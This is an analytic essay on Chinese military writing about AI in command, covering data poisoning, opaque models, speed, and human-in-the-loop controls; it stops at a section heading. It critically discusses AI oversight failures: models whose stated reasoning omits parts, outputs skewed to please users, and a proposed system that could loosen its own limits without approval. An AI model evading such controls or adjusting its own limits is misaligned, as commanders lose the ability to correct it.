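Armies also plant false reports. Writers in CNA's sample expect intelligentized warfare to include falsifying an enemy's data, blocking access to it and tampering with the programs that use it. Chang urges Taiwan's navy to use contaminated data and decoys to defeat Chinese AI wargaming. Such tricks work on people too. In 1944, German commanders kept troops near Calais to meet an Allied army group that was largely fictitious. But with AI, one trick might fool every headquarters that runs the same model before anyone has compared reports. A commander who can doubt the machine's picture is some protection against that, if they have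 another source of information.

### Models that nobody can check

The "black box" objection that the PLA Daily author raised in December 2024 comes from how deep learning works. A program adjusts millions or billions of numbers until its answers are good, but people can't tell from those numbers why it gives a particular answer. PLA writers recognized this as a military weakness by 2020. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report a view that deep learning systems have inherent defects in interpretability and credibility, which leave them "extremely vulnerable to attacks".

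More capable AI may not remove this problem. Modern models can write out their reasoning, but the written version may leave out important parts of it. A reliable way to inspect a model would defeat the argument, but a model can become much more capable without becoming any easier to inspect.

The same opacity also limits what a human check can achieve, because a commander who can't see why the software recommends a plan can only judge the plan itself. A competent staff can find some faults this way, such as fuel that will run out on the third day. But if the plan depends on the software's estimate that the enemy's reserves won't move, the staff may have no independent way to test that estimate. The problem would be worse if the model's outputs were skewed towards what its user wants to hear.

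### Is there a separate case for the operational level?

PLA writers often speak of "higher-level" decisions as if the same reasons for human control applied at both the strategic and operational levels. The table shows what would defeat each argument and how far down the chain of command it applies.

| Argument | What would defeat it | Levels it covers |
|---|---|---|
| People decide wars | Little could, but it allows people to do no more than build machines and set goals | All |
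| Only people can be responsible | A decision to hold officers liable for choices they did not make | All |
| War has political ends | Leaders willing to fix their values in advance | Strategic, and operational where a plan could widen the war |
| Machines lack originality | Machine plans that beat human ones against a live opponent | All |
| Data are scarce | Realistic simulation, or models that reason well about new situations | Mainly strategic |
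| Uncertainty and deception persist | Machines that are harder to fool than a human staff | All |
| Nobody can check the models | A reliable way to inspect their reasoning | All |

None of these arguments applies only to the strategic and operational levels. Most would apply just as well to a company commander, and the exercise that Liu and He describe was about one. Li Xu thought that commanders "at all levels" must personally make decisions and issue combat orders. Outside China, a scholar writing for CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that growing dependence on AI makes human involvement more important across the whole chain of command.

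Pollpeter and Kerrigan's main finding contrasts the strategic level with tactical ones and leaves out the operational level. They see broad agreement on human command at the strategic level, but less agreement on where below it people would control autonomous systems directly. They include developing plans in strategic command, and this is a large part of a theatre headquarters' work. Some of the apparent support for human judgement at the operational level may therefore come from counting campaign plans as strategy.

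Zhu and Cai come closest to defending the operational commander's job, although they don't present their argument that way. They want reconnaissance, decision, manoeuvre, strike and support to fit together in time, and precise timetables to serve the aim of the whole operation. They also want commanders to control the critical points without stifling subordinates' initiative. Much of this work, however, is coordination, which computers do well. In 2019, Yuan Yun's group at the Academy of Military Science was already willing to let commanders give AI part of their authority to assign tasks.

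Other armies have also brought AI into planning. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action for a commander. He credits AI with speeding up operations and reducing the mental load on commanders and staff, but in his subtitle he warns of "forgotten lessons on the nature of war".

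The best reason for humans to keep operational decisions is the same political argument that applies to strategic ones. A theatre commander who chooses between attacking ships at sea and bombing a port in a third country is also choosing how large the war might become, so the argument applies fully. It hardly applies to deciding which brigade should cross a river first or how to share out tanker aircraft among six squadrons. Both kinds of decision reach the same headquarters, often on the same day.

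## Which decisions would machines take, and why at the tactical level?

Many PLA writers expect machines to do most of the fighting at the front while people direct the war from behind it. Li Fenglei and colleagues at an institute of China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, made an early version of this forecast in 2018. According to Iida, they described "machine-led warfare", in which people withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and command the campaign, and machines carry out the tactical side of the war. An officer 1,000 kilometres away can still approve every shot over a radio link, so moving to the rear does not by itself reduce anyone's authority. The main argument for giving up some of that authority is speed.

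### The argument from speed

Military writers often explain this argument with the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that US Air Force colonel John Boyd drew from air combat. Orienting means updating one's picture of the battle with new information. A side that completes the cycle faster keeps changing the situation before its opponent has finished reacting to the last change.

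Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), two civilian academics in Beijing, argue in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, an article on how AI changes war, that AI speeds up the first two stages of the cycle. It speeds up observing by recognising images and signals quickly, and orienting by combining them into a picture. Deciding then becomes the weak point (短板). A modern fighter's radar and data links collect information faster than its pilot can act on it, and the pilot's reactions have biological limits. Jia and Wang conclude that AI could take part in the decision, or even lead it, and pass the result straight on to be carried out. An article in PLA Daily (2021) points out that hypersonic missiles and other fast, precise weapons also leave less time for every stage.

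The time a human takes to decide matters more as the rest of a strike gets faster. Suppose, as an invented example, that a strike takes 100 minutes, with 60 to find and identify the target, 10 for a commander to decide and 30 for an aircraft to arrive. Removing the commander's 10 minutes would save a tenth of the time. If better sensors and closer drones cut the other two steps to 5 minutes each, the strike would take 20 minutes, and removing the commander's 10 minutes would save half.

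This argument supports making decisions faster more strongly than it supports removing the person who makes them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003), Major General Daniel Leaf of the US Air Force compared two training flights. British Harrier pilots who received directions step by step needed about ten minutes just to find their target. F-16 pilots who received the key facts over a simple data link found and attacked theirs in less than a minute. Pilots were in control on both flights, and the F-16 pilots were faster because they received the information in a better form.

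The machine's choices also have to be good enough. A missile battery that fires 30 seconds sooner at an airliner has gained nothing.

Kania finds that Chinese military thinkers expect a faster tempo to require closer integration of human and machine intelligence, but this leaves open whether a person approves each action. Their interest in speed has continued. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) describes Chinese commentary that gives more weight to the speed, resilience and cost of the whole system than to any single platform. That system includes decision-makers as well as sensors and weapons, so delays at headquarters can cancel out the advantage of a faster missile.

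### Three days to ten minutes

In PLA Daily on 18 May 2021, Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu tried to quantify this trend. They wrote that the OODA cycle took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, about three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. They added that drones found and struck targets almost in real time in the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, and concluded that war was entering an age of "instant kills" (秒杀).

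They cited no source and did not explain when the timing starts or stops. American accounts suggest that some of the figures measure only the time between spotting one target and attacking it, not a whole army's decision cycle.

The figure for Afghanistan matches a single air strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002) describes how a controller near the front saw Taliban troops and tanks on a ridge, measured their position with a laser and sent the coordinates to the theatre command centre. The centre passed them to a B-52 bomber overhead, which struck 19 minutes after the process began. The article gives this as an example of how quick targeting could sometimes be, and adds that most targeting took much longer. The match could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the figure given for the whole war comes from one unusually fast strike.

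The figure for Iraq looks more like a goal than a result. In the same 2002 article, General John Jumper, then head of the US Air Force, thought the time from a sensor spotting a target to a weapon locking on could fall to ten minutes or less. In March 2003, when the invasion began, the magazine still described less than ten minutes as something the Air Force wanted. StrategyPage (2003), a military news site and a weaker source, reported that strikes on fleeting targets in Iraq often took as little as 20 minutes but usually closer to an hour.

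The three-hour figure for Kosovo is harder to compare because more than a dozen countries had a vote on what to bomb, and approving a fixed target took 14 days on average. Three hours might still be right for tanks and other targets that appeared during a mission, but the figure would then exclude fixed targets, which took the longest to approve.

The last entry is also odd, because American operators could already fire missiles from Predator drones in near real time by 2003, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Putting the camera and the missile on the same aircraft made this possible, so the step from ten minutes to "real time" does not represent 17 years of steady progress.

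Armies attack fleeting targets faster than they did in 1991. But the five figures don't measure the same thing, so the 432-fold fall from three days to ten minutes has no clear meaning. Even if the figures were accurate, they would be poor evidence for replacing people, because people approved the American strikes. The figures would show how much faster people can work with better sensors, links and rules.

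Much of the delay had little to do with human thinking. Leaf pointed out that if an aircraft is 20 minutes from the target, no data link can produce a strike in nine minutes. The strike on the ridge was quick partly because the controller already had permission to order attacks on tanks in that area. A commander can therefore save time by delegating to either a person or a machine.

Li, Zhang and Cao wrote their article to warn about the new challenges of intelligentized warfare, one of which is that risk grows with a machine's autonomy. They did not use their numbers to call for machines to take over.

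### What the machines would decide

The decisions that Chinese writers would hand over to machines range from keeping a drone in formation to opening fire. Yuan Yun and colleagues, writing in 2019, went furthest. In Iida's summary, they wrote that AI reacts overwhelmingly faster than people and that the transfer of authority over targets and permission to attack was already accelerating. They wanted machines to have command authority in missile, air and network defence, so that slow human reactions would not cause failures. But they wanted a person to command directly, even at the tactical level, if an operation is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in a complex environment.

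Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong of the National Defense University proposed a more modest division of labor in PLA Daily (2023), for formations that mix crewed and uncrewed platforms. Software would do much of the fast, repetitive calculation and suggest new plans as threats change, so the formation's commander could concentrate on high-level decisions and on confirming key events. They thought the uncrewed platforms of the time depended too much on human control to keep up in intense combat.

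Zhao and Lü also warned that more direct control is not always better. A ground unit that fires long-range weapons may need a reconnaissance drone's pictures, but it gains nothing from flying the drone as well. The extra work can distract it from its own job.

The table lists the main decisions these writers discuss.

| Decision | Who proposes it | What the machine would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Air and missile defence | Yuan and colleagues, 2019, in Iida | Which threats to engage and whether to fire |
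| Network defence | Yuan and colleagues, 2019, in Iida | How to respond to an attack on a network |
| Target matching | Zhang Long and colleagues, 2026 | Which unit takes which target |
| Routes and radio frequencies | Zhang Long and colleagues, 2026 | Changes that prevent collisions and interference |
| Formation and evasion | Zhao and Lü in PLA Daily, 2023 | How uncrewed platforms keep position and avoid threats |
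| Swarm coordination | Chai Shan, 2019, in Iida | How drones organise themselves and adapt |
| Electronic warfare | Jia and Wang, 2020 | How to counter an unfamiliar radar or radio |

These decisions differ greatly in how much harm a mistake could do. Two drones that choose a poor route lose some time or fuel, but a missile battery that picks the wrong target may kill an aircrew. Electronic warfare usually falls between them, because a bad choice may leave an aircraft exposed but the jamming itself rarely kills anyone. Older jamming systems use fixed responses against known equipment, while Jia and Wang describe American research on systems that learn to recognise an unknown radar and devise a new countermeasure during the fight.

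Speed is a stronger reason for autonomy in some rows of the table than in others. Swarms need autonomy mainly because they contain too many drones for a person to direct one by one. If a person needs ten seconds to direct each drone, giving one instruction to each of 300 drones takes 50 minutes. Jamming is another reason for autonomy, because a drone that needs approval cannot receive it while its link is broken.

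Jia and Wang also argue that AI fits the tactical level because it works best on tasks with clear boundaries, explicit rules and results that are easy to score. Many tactical tasks are like this. In a simulated dogfight, for example, one aircraft shoots down the other, and a program can practise thousands of times. They cite a 2020 trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a program beat a skilled American fighter pilot 5–0. They doubt that the great powers' strategic problems can always become games with clear rules.

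That reason has weakened since 2020. Jia and Wang were writing about systems trained for one narrow task, and today's general-purpose models can work on much messier problems. The argument from speed has not weakened in the same way, because people's reaction times haven't changed.

### Zhang Long's network of units

A PLA Daily article by Zhang Long and colleagues (8 December 2026) describes most fully how machines might share out tactical decisions. In their scheme, software draws tasks from a commander's intent and units claim them. Much of the article is about how units could do this without a central dispatcher.

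Before the battle, every unit loads the same pre-trained store of tactics, which includes rules of engagement, plans for working together and the features of likely targets. Units that later see only fragments of the battle should rank the threats in much the same order, even if they cannot communicate.

During the battle, the system treats sensing, communications and firepower as separate services that any unit can call on. One drone might find a target, a second relay its position and a third attack it. If two routes cross or two radios interfere, the units compare their planned times, positions and frequencies and make the change that achieves the most while giving up the least.

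Units that lose contact would watch each other with cameras and infrared sensors. In the paper's example, an attacking unit sees its wingman climb to lure the enemy and start jamming. It infers that the feint has begun, then dives and attacks from the flank without receiving an order. The danger is a wrong inference. An aircraft might also climb because it has been hit, and units with identical training would probably all misread the climb in the same way.

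Each unit can adapt within its boundaries, and the system adjusts other units only when a disruption passes a set threshold. A small disruption, such as one drone avoiding a radar, therefore does not make the whole force replan. Past the threshold, machines replan more widely, and the paper does not mention passing the problem to a commander.

Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng are more cautious in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, which PLA Daily published on 12 November 2026. They too would spread decisions widely, using rules to delegate authority to a mass of "micro decision centres" (微决策中心). Commanders would focus mainly on writing those rules before the fight. But Sheng and colleagues also want human review points in the chain of decisions, and they would hand a case to a person whenever the system's confidence is low.

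A system can be confident and badly wrong, so a confidence test would miss some serious errors. A disruption threshold would miss an attack on the wrong target that goes exactly to plan. An army that used both safeguards would still need to decide which kinds of action always require a person.

The PLA would also have to decide who may change the thresholds. Zhang Long and colleagues want software to fight simulated battles to find better weights and more precise thresholds, and would let units adjust some of their settings when they meet an unfamiliar enemy. They don't specify who would approve the changes. If the software can loosen its own limits without approval, the commander who set them has much less control than the scheme suggests. The article describes how such a system ought to work and reports no test of one.

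### "Tactical" describes the level, "time-critical" the clock

PLA writers often treat tactical decisions and urgent decisions as the same thing. The two often coincide, but some tactical decisions are not urgent, and some decisions above the tactical level lose their value if made too late.

| Level | Minutes or seconds | Hours or days |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Shooting down an incoming missile | Boarding a slow freighter |
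| Operational | Diverting scarce aircraft to launchers that have just appeared | Assigning next week's patrol areas |
| Strategic | Responding to a warning of nuclear attack | Beginning a blockade |

In Kosovo, bombing one building was a tactical act, but NATO governments took an average of two weeks to approve each fixed target because they cared about the political consequences. Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers in 1991 posed the opposite problem. Attacking them was extremely urgent because they could fire and drive away before American aircraft found them, but it was also more than a tactical matter, since Iraq was firing some of the missiles at Israel to draw it into the war.

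The argument from speed applies to the whole left-hand column of the table, but hardly any of these writers would accept it in the strategic row. The political argument for human control applies most strongly to the bottom row, whether the decision is urgent or not. "Tactical" is therefore only a rough label for decisions that are both urgent and limited in their consequences, and even a single tactical act can sometimes widen a war. Yuan and colleagues made exceptions for politically sensitive operations, which suggests that they saw this difficulty.

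Urgency also depends partly on earlier choices. A ship close to an enemy coast has less warning of a missile than one farther out, so a commander who keeps ships farther away may be able to leave more decisions to people.

### An invented case

Suppose a Chinese theatre command is blockading an island. The CMC allows the command's ships to shoot down missiles aimed at them but forbids attacks on any third country's ships without CMC approval. Software allocates tasks and can fire defensive missiles when a captain has switched it to automatic. Everything in this example is invented.

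| Time | Decision | Level | Time available | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | Whether to begin the blockade, and within what limits | Strategic | 3 days | The CMC |
| Day 4, 06:00 | Which plan to use | Operational | 6 hours | The theatre commander, after software compares the options |
| Day 4, 12:00 | Which ship patrols which area | Operational | 2 hours | Software, with two changes by the commander |
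| Day 6, 08:00 | Whether to switch missile defence to automatic | Tactical | 1 hour | The destroyer's captain |
| Day 6, 14:00:08 | Which ship fires at each of four incoming missiles, and whether to fire | Tactical | 152 seconds | Software |
| Day 6, 14:01:00 | Which ship takes over when a frigate's launcher fails | Tactical | 100 seconds | Software |
| Day 6, 14:10 | Whether to pull back from the third-country warship that fired | Operational | 10 minutes | The theatre commander |
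| Day 6, 14:10 | Whether to sink that warship before it can fire again | Strategic | 20 minutes | The CMC |
| Day 6, 16:00 | Whether to board an unidentified freighter | Tactical | 3 hours | The destroyer's captain |

On Day 6 the software decides in seconds, but it can fire only because the captain switched it to automatic that morning. The captain had an hour to think about that choice and could have reversed it at any time before the attack.

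The captain may not have needed to delegate. A drone detects the four missiles when they are 60 kilometres from the ships and flying at 0.3 kilometres a second, so they will hit in 200 seconds. The software takes 8 seconds to sort them, and the ships must fire at least 40 seconds before impact. That leaves 152 seconds, or 38 for each missile, which is probably enough for a trained captain to approve every launch.

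If the missiles flew at 0.9 kilometres a second and the other figures stayed the same, they would arrive in about 67 seconds. The captain would have roughly 19 seconds in total, or less than 5 for each missile. This shorter time makes the argument for letting the software fire much stronger, even though the level of command is the same.

The decision about the warship is urgent too, and it could bring another country fully into the war. The theatre commander can pull the ships out of range, which gives the CMC more than 20 minutes to decide. The freighter is a tactical problem, but it is 60 kilometres away and moving at 20 kilometres an hour. The captain has time to call it on the radio, send a helicopter to look and ask headquarters for advice, so urgency is no reason to let a machine decide whether to board it.

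## Where do PLA writers place humans: in, on or out of the loop?

Most PLA writers would put people in more than one of these positions at once, with a commander approving some of a machine's actions, watching others and leaving the rest to the machine. There is no good evidence that any PLA author has proposed keeping people in the loop at the strategic level, on it at the operational level and out of it at the tactical level. The closest match is a contrast between strategic and tactical decisions that Pollpeter and Kerrigan, writing outside China, draw in their own summary of dozens of articles. It has no middle step for the operational level.

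### What individual writers propose

The labels in the last column of this table are inferred from the job each writer gives the machine and are usually not the writer's own.

| Writers | Date | What they propose or expect | Where that leaves the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Minghai | January 2019 | People make the high-level choices in some decisions, but neural networks eventually make strategy | In for some decisions, out for others |
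| Yuan Yun and colleagues | April 2019 | People keep the final say on strategy, and machines command missile, air and network defence | In for strategy, on or out for fast defence |
| Chai Shan | June 2019 | AI command systems work so quickly that they replace people | Out |
| Li Xu | October 2019 | Commanders at all levels personally make decisions and issue combat orders | In |
| Fu Wanjuan and colleagues | January 2020 | People shape the software, data and goals, and AI carries out the mission | Out during the mission |
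| Sheng Fei and colleagues | November 2026 | Small decision centres act under rules, and doubtful cases go to a person | In for doubtful cases, on or out for the rest |
| Zhang Long and colleagues | December 2026 | Units choose tasks and adapt within set bounds | On or out, within the bounds |
| Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan | December 2026 | A person is the last "gate" for plans and intervenes in major actions | In for plans, on during execution |

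Li Minghai fits the level-by-level scheme worst, because he forecasts that people will be out of the loop at the level where the scheme keeps them in. Yuan's group departs from it in the opposite direction, because they want a person to command some tactical operations directly. They seem to sort decisions by how fast and how political they are at least as much as by level.

Some of these disagreements are also smaller than they look. Chai predicted what would happen, while Li Xu said what commanders must do. An officer could expect people to lose control of the fighting and still think they should keep it.

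### The case that the human role will shrink

Several writers expect people to give up control gradually. Wu Mingxi's *Intelligent Warfare* develops theoretical frameworks for military AI, and a three-stage scheme is often credited to him. In this scheme, people first lead with help from uncrewed systems, then assist while those systems lead, and finally only write the rules while machines do the fighting. The attribution is unconfirmed, so the scheme is weak evidence of Wu's views and even weaker evidence of the PLA's.

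Even without Wu, there is a case for expecting something like it, starting with competition. The contributor to PLA Daily who warned in May 2020 that human supervision might disappear also explained why armies might let that happen. AI may help win a strategic advantage, the contributor argued, and no great power dares to fall behind a rival, so each will adopt systems that look very risky. The contributor called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be safer if neither raced.

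A military can also remove people from the loop in small steps that each look sensible on their own. In an invented example, a navy tests a ship's missile defences 1,000 times, with an operator who can veto each shot. The software correctly identifies 990 enemy missiles but mistakes ten friendly aircraft for missiles. The operator's vetoes save four of the aircraft but let 20 of the missiles through. If better software makes only two mistakes and the operator still catches 40% of them, the vetoes save about one aircraft and still let 20 missiles through. The veto therefore looks worse as the software improves, and a navy worried about its ships will probably remove it.

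*Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023), published in a US Marine Corps journal, describes a similar shift. Zweibelson sees operators moving from in the loop to on the loop as AI takes on more decisions, "whether tactical or even strategic", and expects them to eventually fall off the loop because they are too slow.

This seems right as a forecast for missile defence, but counting aircraft against missiles treats every mistake as equal, and one of the aircraft might be an airliner whose loss brings another country into the war. The tests may also leave out the enemy's best tricks, which are the cases where an independent human check would help most. Nobody can run 1,000 test wars, so a headquarters would have no such tally to justify handing over strategy. Much more general AI might handle strategy well without such a tally, but a government that relied on it would have little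 evidence that it could be trusted. PLA Daily carried an article on that kind of AI in January 2025, available in English as Rong and Hu (2025), *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*.

Competition could still push an army to take humans out of the loop. The 2020 contributor imagined a fully automated battlefield on which AI picks out targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, as soon as war begins. Each side would have less time to respond and be more tempted to strike first, and a mistaken strategic decision could be catastrophic. The contributor meant this scenario as a reason for alarm rather than an argument for removing people.

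### Sun and Li's four warnings

Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan, writing in December 2026, accept most of the technology but object to its possible effects on commanders. They discuss four benefits of AI in command and give a warning with each.

The first benefit is a better picture of the battlefield, but constantly updated displays can make commanders think they have a "God's-eye view" (上帝视角). Sun and Li argue that deepfakes, polluted data and attempts to deceive algorithms have thickened the fog of war. Because a commander who trusts the display may underestimate the enemy or act on false information, Sun and Li want commanders to check reports against one another and stay suspicious.

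Software can also produce a "nearly perfect" plan quickly. A commander may get so used to obeying the algorithm that they hand over the final decision on matters of life and death almost without noticing. These writers think a machine can do things correctly, but choosing the right thing to do still depends on a person's experience, intuition and sense of responsibility, so they make a person the last and most important check. If the system issues orders during battle that logically conflict with the operational design, they say people should step in at once and take back the authority to decide.

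Sun and Li also tell senior commanders to resist the "impulse" to run single tactical actions and do their subordinates' jobs for them. Modern networks make this tempting because they can carry an order from a senior headquarters straight to the last unit in the chain, and that unit's reports straight back. They argue that a general who is directing one platoon has stopped watching the rest of the battle.

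The last warning is about the opposite mistake, delegating too much. Command is easier to spread out when units can find and strike targets by themselves, but too much delegation can scatter the force, its fire and its supplies. Units without firm rules may chase destruction for its own sake and break the rules of engagement, or even cross political red lines. Sun and Li write that delegating power is a means and controlling it is the bottom line (放权是手段、控权是底线). They say that while units act autonomously, the commander should still intervene to a "moderate" (适度) degree in major actions, key points and thresholds for action.

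The article is unusually specific for this debate. Its rule on taking back authority is the most useful part, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. Suppose the planners wrote that a bridge must be spared because the army will need it tomorrow, and the software orders aircraft to bomb it. Anyone who reads the order can see the conflict. But if the planners forgot to mention the bridge, the order doesn't conflict with the plan and the rule doesn't help. Someone also has to read the orders. A system that issues 600 an hour leaves six seconds for each, so a second program would probably check them and show people only the ones it flags. The human check would then depend on how well that program works.

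Sun and Li do not define "moderate". That is understandable in a short newspaper article, but a commander under pressure could use the word to justify almost any amount of intervention.

### The means of control

To follow advice like this, a commander needs ways to grant a machine authority, monitor how the machine uses it and take it back. In a hypothetical mission that shows how these methods differ, a commander sends 12 armed drones to destroy four mobile radars in a valley that also contains a town.

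In April 2023 a contributor to PLA Daily described uncrewed platforms that follow orders within limits set beforehand, which cover when a mission starts, when it ends and what the platforms may do in between. For the valley, the mission might start when all 12 drones are in position and end when the four radars are destroyed or at 15:00, whichever comes first. The drones may not leave the valley or attack anything within 500 metres of the town. Limits like these work when nobody is watching, but they cover only what the planners thought of. They would allow an attack on a radar 600 metres from the town, for example, even if it were parked next to a field hospital.

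**Approval** can apply to a single strike, as when a drone finds a radar, sends a picture and waits, and the officer refuses because the picture shows a hospital. An officer who approves "all radars in the valley" in advance is instead setting another limit on what the drone may attack.

Under supervision, the drones attack by themselves while an officer watches and can stop them. How well this works depends on how many drones the officer can follow. If the officer can properly watch only three video feeds, nine of the 12 drones are effectively unsupervised.

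Under a threshold for intervention, the system alerts a person when something unusual happens, such as the loss of two drones or the appearance of a target that isn't on the list. This lets one officer oversee many machines. However, crossing Zhang Long's threshold for wider replanning need not trigger an alert.

The officer **withdraws authority** by taking control after deciding that something has gone wrong. But if it takes 20 seconds to understand what each drone is doing, it takes four minutes to check all 12, and the drones have to do something in the meantime. Withdrawal will usually be safer if the officer can take back only part of the authority, by forbidding the drones to fire but letting them keep flying themselves.

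These controls can partly replace one another. An army that sets tight limits needs less supervision, and one that requires approval for every shot can set looser limits. But a person can use approval, supervision and withdrawal only while the action is under way.

### Delegating to sergeants and to software

The PLA is also trying to delegate more to people. PLA Daily reported in June 2026 that an air force regiment in the Central Theatre Command had divided its troops into "modules" with jobs such as low-altitude defence and ammunition supply, and had put sergeants in charge of them. Until then, battalion and company officers had managed all the equipment and its operators, which made the unit slow to react. Officers now assign the core task, and the sergeants decide how to mobilise, move in convoy, camouflage the position and pack up the equipment. The newspaper does not list opening fire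 among the sergeants' decisions.

One of the sergeants, Qin Jinchuan, runs a missile-launch module. His superiors rejected the first movement plan he submitted after his training because he had worked out the procedure but hadn't considered concealment, emergencies or ammunition supply. He then went back to learn from the battalion and company officers. The story is military publicity and has no measurements, but it describes a sensible way to delegate. The officers could see what Qin had left out, make him learn it and then give him more authority. A staff can also reject a bad plan from software, but it is harder to know whether an updated program has learned the general lesson or only how to get that kind of plan approved.

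Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao, writing the same month, said commanders should decide how closely to control subordinates by considering the nature of the task, the complexity of the environment and the subordinates' overall ability. They were writing about commanders and units, but the same factors apply to machines. For example, a reliable drone on a simple task over open sea needs less control than the same drone over a city.

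In October 2026 another contributor to PLA Daily called adjustable delegation "dynamic authorization" (动态授权) and made it one of the mechanisms that would support "flexible command" (柔性指挥), along with coordination across domains and recovery after damage. Flexible command calls for more resilient headquarters, more flexible groupings of forces and quicker command procedures. The word "dynamic" implies that a commander can widen or narrow delegated authority as the battle changes. For example, a destroyer's captain might get permission to use automatic missile defence during an attack and lose it when airliners return to the area.

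Flexible command assumes centralized, unified command, so it doesn't make lower levels independent. A higher level temporarily gives them more authority to act. The concept doesn't specify how much of that authority software may exercise.

Outside analysts see a similar mixture in how the PLA treats its officers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* describes front-line commanders' ability to plan their own measures towards higher-level objectives as critical to the PLA's idea of execution in battle. Kania finds that the PLA stresses centralized command at the strategic level and in coordinating joint operations, but also recognises that commanders need to use their initiative. She thinks the theatre commands could combine the two approaches at different echelons and on different missions, and appear to be training to do so. A commander who delegates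 within limits would therefore be doing something familiar, but this doesn't show that the PLA would give a machine the same freedom as an officer.

### When communications fail

Approval, supervision and withdrawal all need a working link between the person and the machine. In November 2026 a contributor to PLA Daily cited media reports from Ukraine to show that this link can be fragile. According to the reports, Russian drones used thermal imaging to find Ukrainian Starlink satellite internet terminals, which small attack drones and artillery then destroyed. Ukrainian forces kept their command links open through a tactical network on the ground.

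The PLA has prepared for this problem at the higher levels. Kania describes a national defence network built around underground fibre-optic cables and supplemented by satellites and short-wave radio, and judges that China's command systems are more resilient and have more backups than the Western systems China learned from. This helps a theatre headquarters much more than a drone 200 kilometres out to sea, because the drone can't connect to a buried cable.

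The army therefore has to decide beforehand what a machine does when it loses contact. If the 12 drones fly home, the enemy can defeat them by jamming the link. If they circle and wait, they use up fuel and make easy targets. If they carry on, the mission can still succeed, but the jamming has taken the person out of the loop. Zhang Long and colleagues prefer that the drones carry on. Sun and Li's rule about taking back authority can't work during a blackout, because the order to stop wouldn't arrive.

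A time limit would help. The commander could give the drones permission to fire for 15 minutes and renew it by radio while the attack is going well. If the link fails, the permission expires without anyone sending an order. The enemy could still try to jam the drones for 15 minutes and then move the radars in safety, so a shorter limit gives the commander more control but makes the drones easier to beat.

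### When the action ends before a person can react

For a very fast weapon, whether a supervisor is on the loop can depend on whether "the action" means one shot or the whole engagement.

A ship's gun might start on a new target every four seconds, while its supervisor needs ten seconds to notice a mistake and switch it off. If the gun starts firing at friendly aircraft, it will begin attacks on three of them, at zero, four and eight seconds, before the supervisor stops it. The supervisor cannot save the first aircraft but may save the fourth. The supervisor is therefore out of the loop for any single target but on the loop over an hour of fighting.

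That weaker kind of supervision is still useful if the damage builds up slowly, but it is almost useless if 100 drones attack within the same ten seconds, because the attack will be over before the supervisor can stop it.

Whether a supervisor is on the loop also depends on how long an action stays reversible. Nobody can call back a shell once it is fired, but a drone that takes 30 seconds to dive on its target might be able to break off for the first 25. A supervisor who needs ten seconds to intervene is therefore on the loop for the drone but out of it for the gun. An army that says its people are on the loop should be able to state how long its supervisors need and how long they have before the action can't be undone.

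The missile defence that Yuan's group proposed probably puts people out of the loop for individual shots. Sun and Li's call for intervention at key thresholds also depends on reaction time, because a warning has to reach the commander in time to act on it. If there isn't time, the commander has to impose the control before the shooting starts. The ship's captain could, for example, let the gun engage only two targets before it needs permission again. In the worst case, the gun would then engage two friendly aircraft instead of three, but if five real missiles arrived together, it would stop after the second.

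## Which humans hold the authority, and how does Party control affect delegation?

The captain in these invented examples decides alone, but on a real Chinese warship the captain shares authority with a political officer of equal standing, and both work under a Communist Party committee. PLA writers who say that "people" must have the final word could mean the captain, the political officer or the committee. Which of them has the final word affects how long a decision takes and who can delegate it to a machine.

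### Commander, commissar and committee

The Party keeps its own organisation inside the PLA, which Yuhan Lim (2026) describes in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* Units from the regiment upwards have a Party committee, and five or six of its leading members form a standing committee that runs the unit from day to day. The standing committee decides all "major issues", including military affairs, political work and logistics. The political officer, called a commissar at these levels, usually chairs it as secretary, with the commander as deputy. The commander then carries out its military decisions and the commissar its political ones.

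This arrangement is officially called 党委统一的集体领导下的首长分工负责制, a term translated in The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'*. It means roughly that a unit's heads divide the work under the collective leadership of its Party committee.

Smaller units have political officers too. Lin, who let the tired soldiers rest in the 77th Group Army's role-play, is a political instructor, the company-level equivalent of a commissar. The human who outdid the AI in that exercise was therefore the Party's representative, not the company commander.

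Many commissars started on the command track, and naval commissars must study naval operations and pass exams. In a 1988 clash with Vietnam, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* took over from the captain, who had fallen ill, according to Medill National Security Zone's *Political commissars are a mainstay of the Chinese navy*. Commissars also tell the commander's superior how well they think the commander is performing. Some scholars still think that commanders dominate in practice, partly because they and their subordinates outnumber the political officers on the Party committees. Yuhan Lim considers the evidence for this uncertain.

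The CMC is itself a Party committee, but under the "chairman responsibility system" (军委主席负责制), its chairman commands the armed forces and decides all major issues of defence and military building. Leaders of the CMC's Political Work Department described this system in an interview, translated by CSIS, about the Party-building regulations that the Politburo passed in June 2020. At the strategic level, the human decision-maker is therefore mainly Xi Jinping.

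The same regulations treat theatre Party committees as a separate category and specify who leads the Party organisations of units on combat missions, so the Party's chain of authority continues in combat. Outsiders know less about the details because the PLA releases only part of its rules. The full text of the revised Political Work Regulations of February 2021 had not been published when 陳 and 莊 (2021) analysed them in *解讀共軍2021年修頒「政工條例」*, an article in a Taiwanese military journal.

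### What changes in combat

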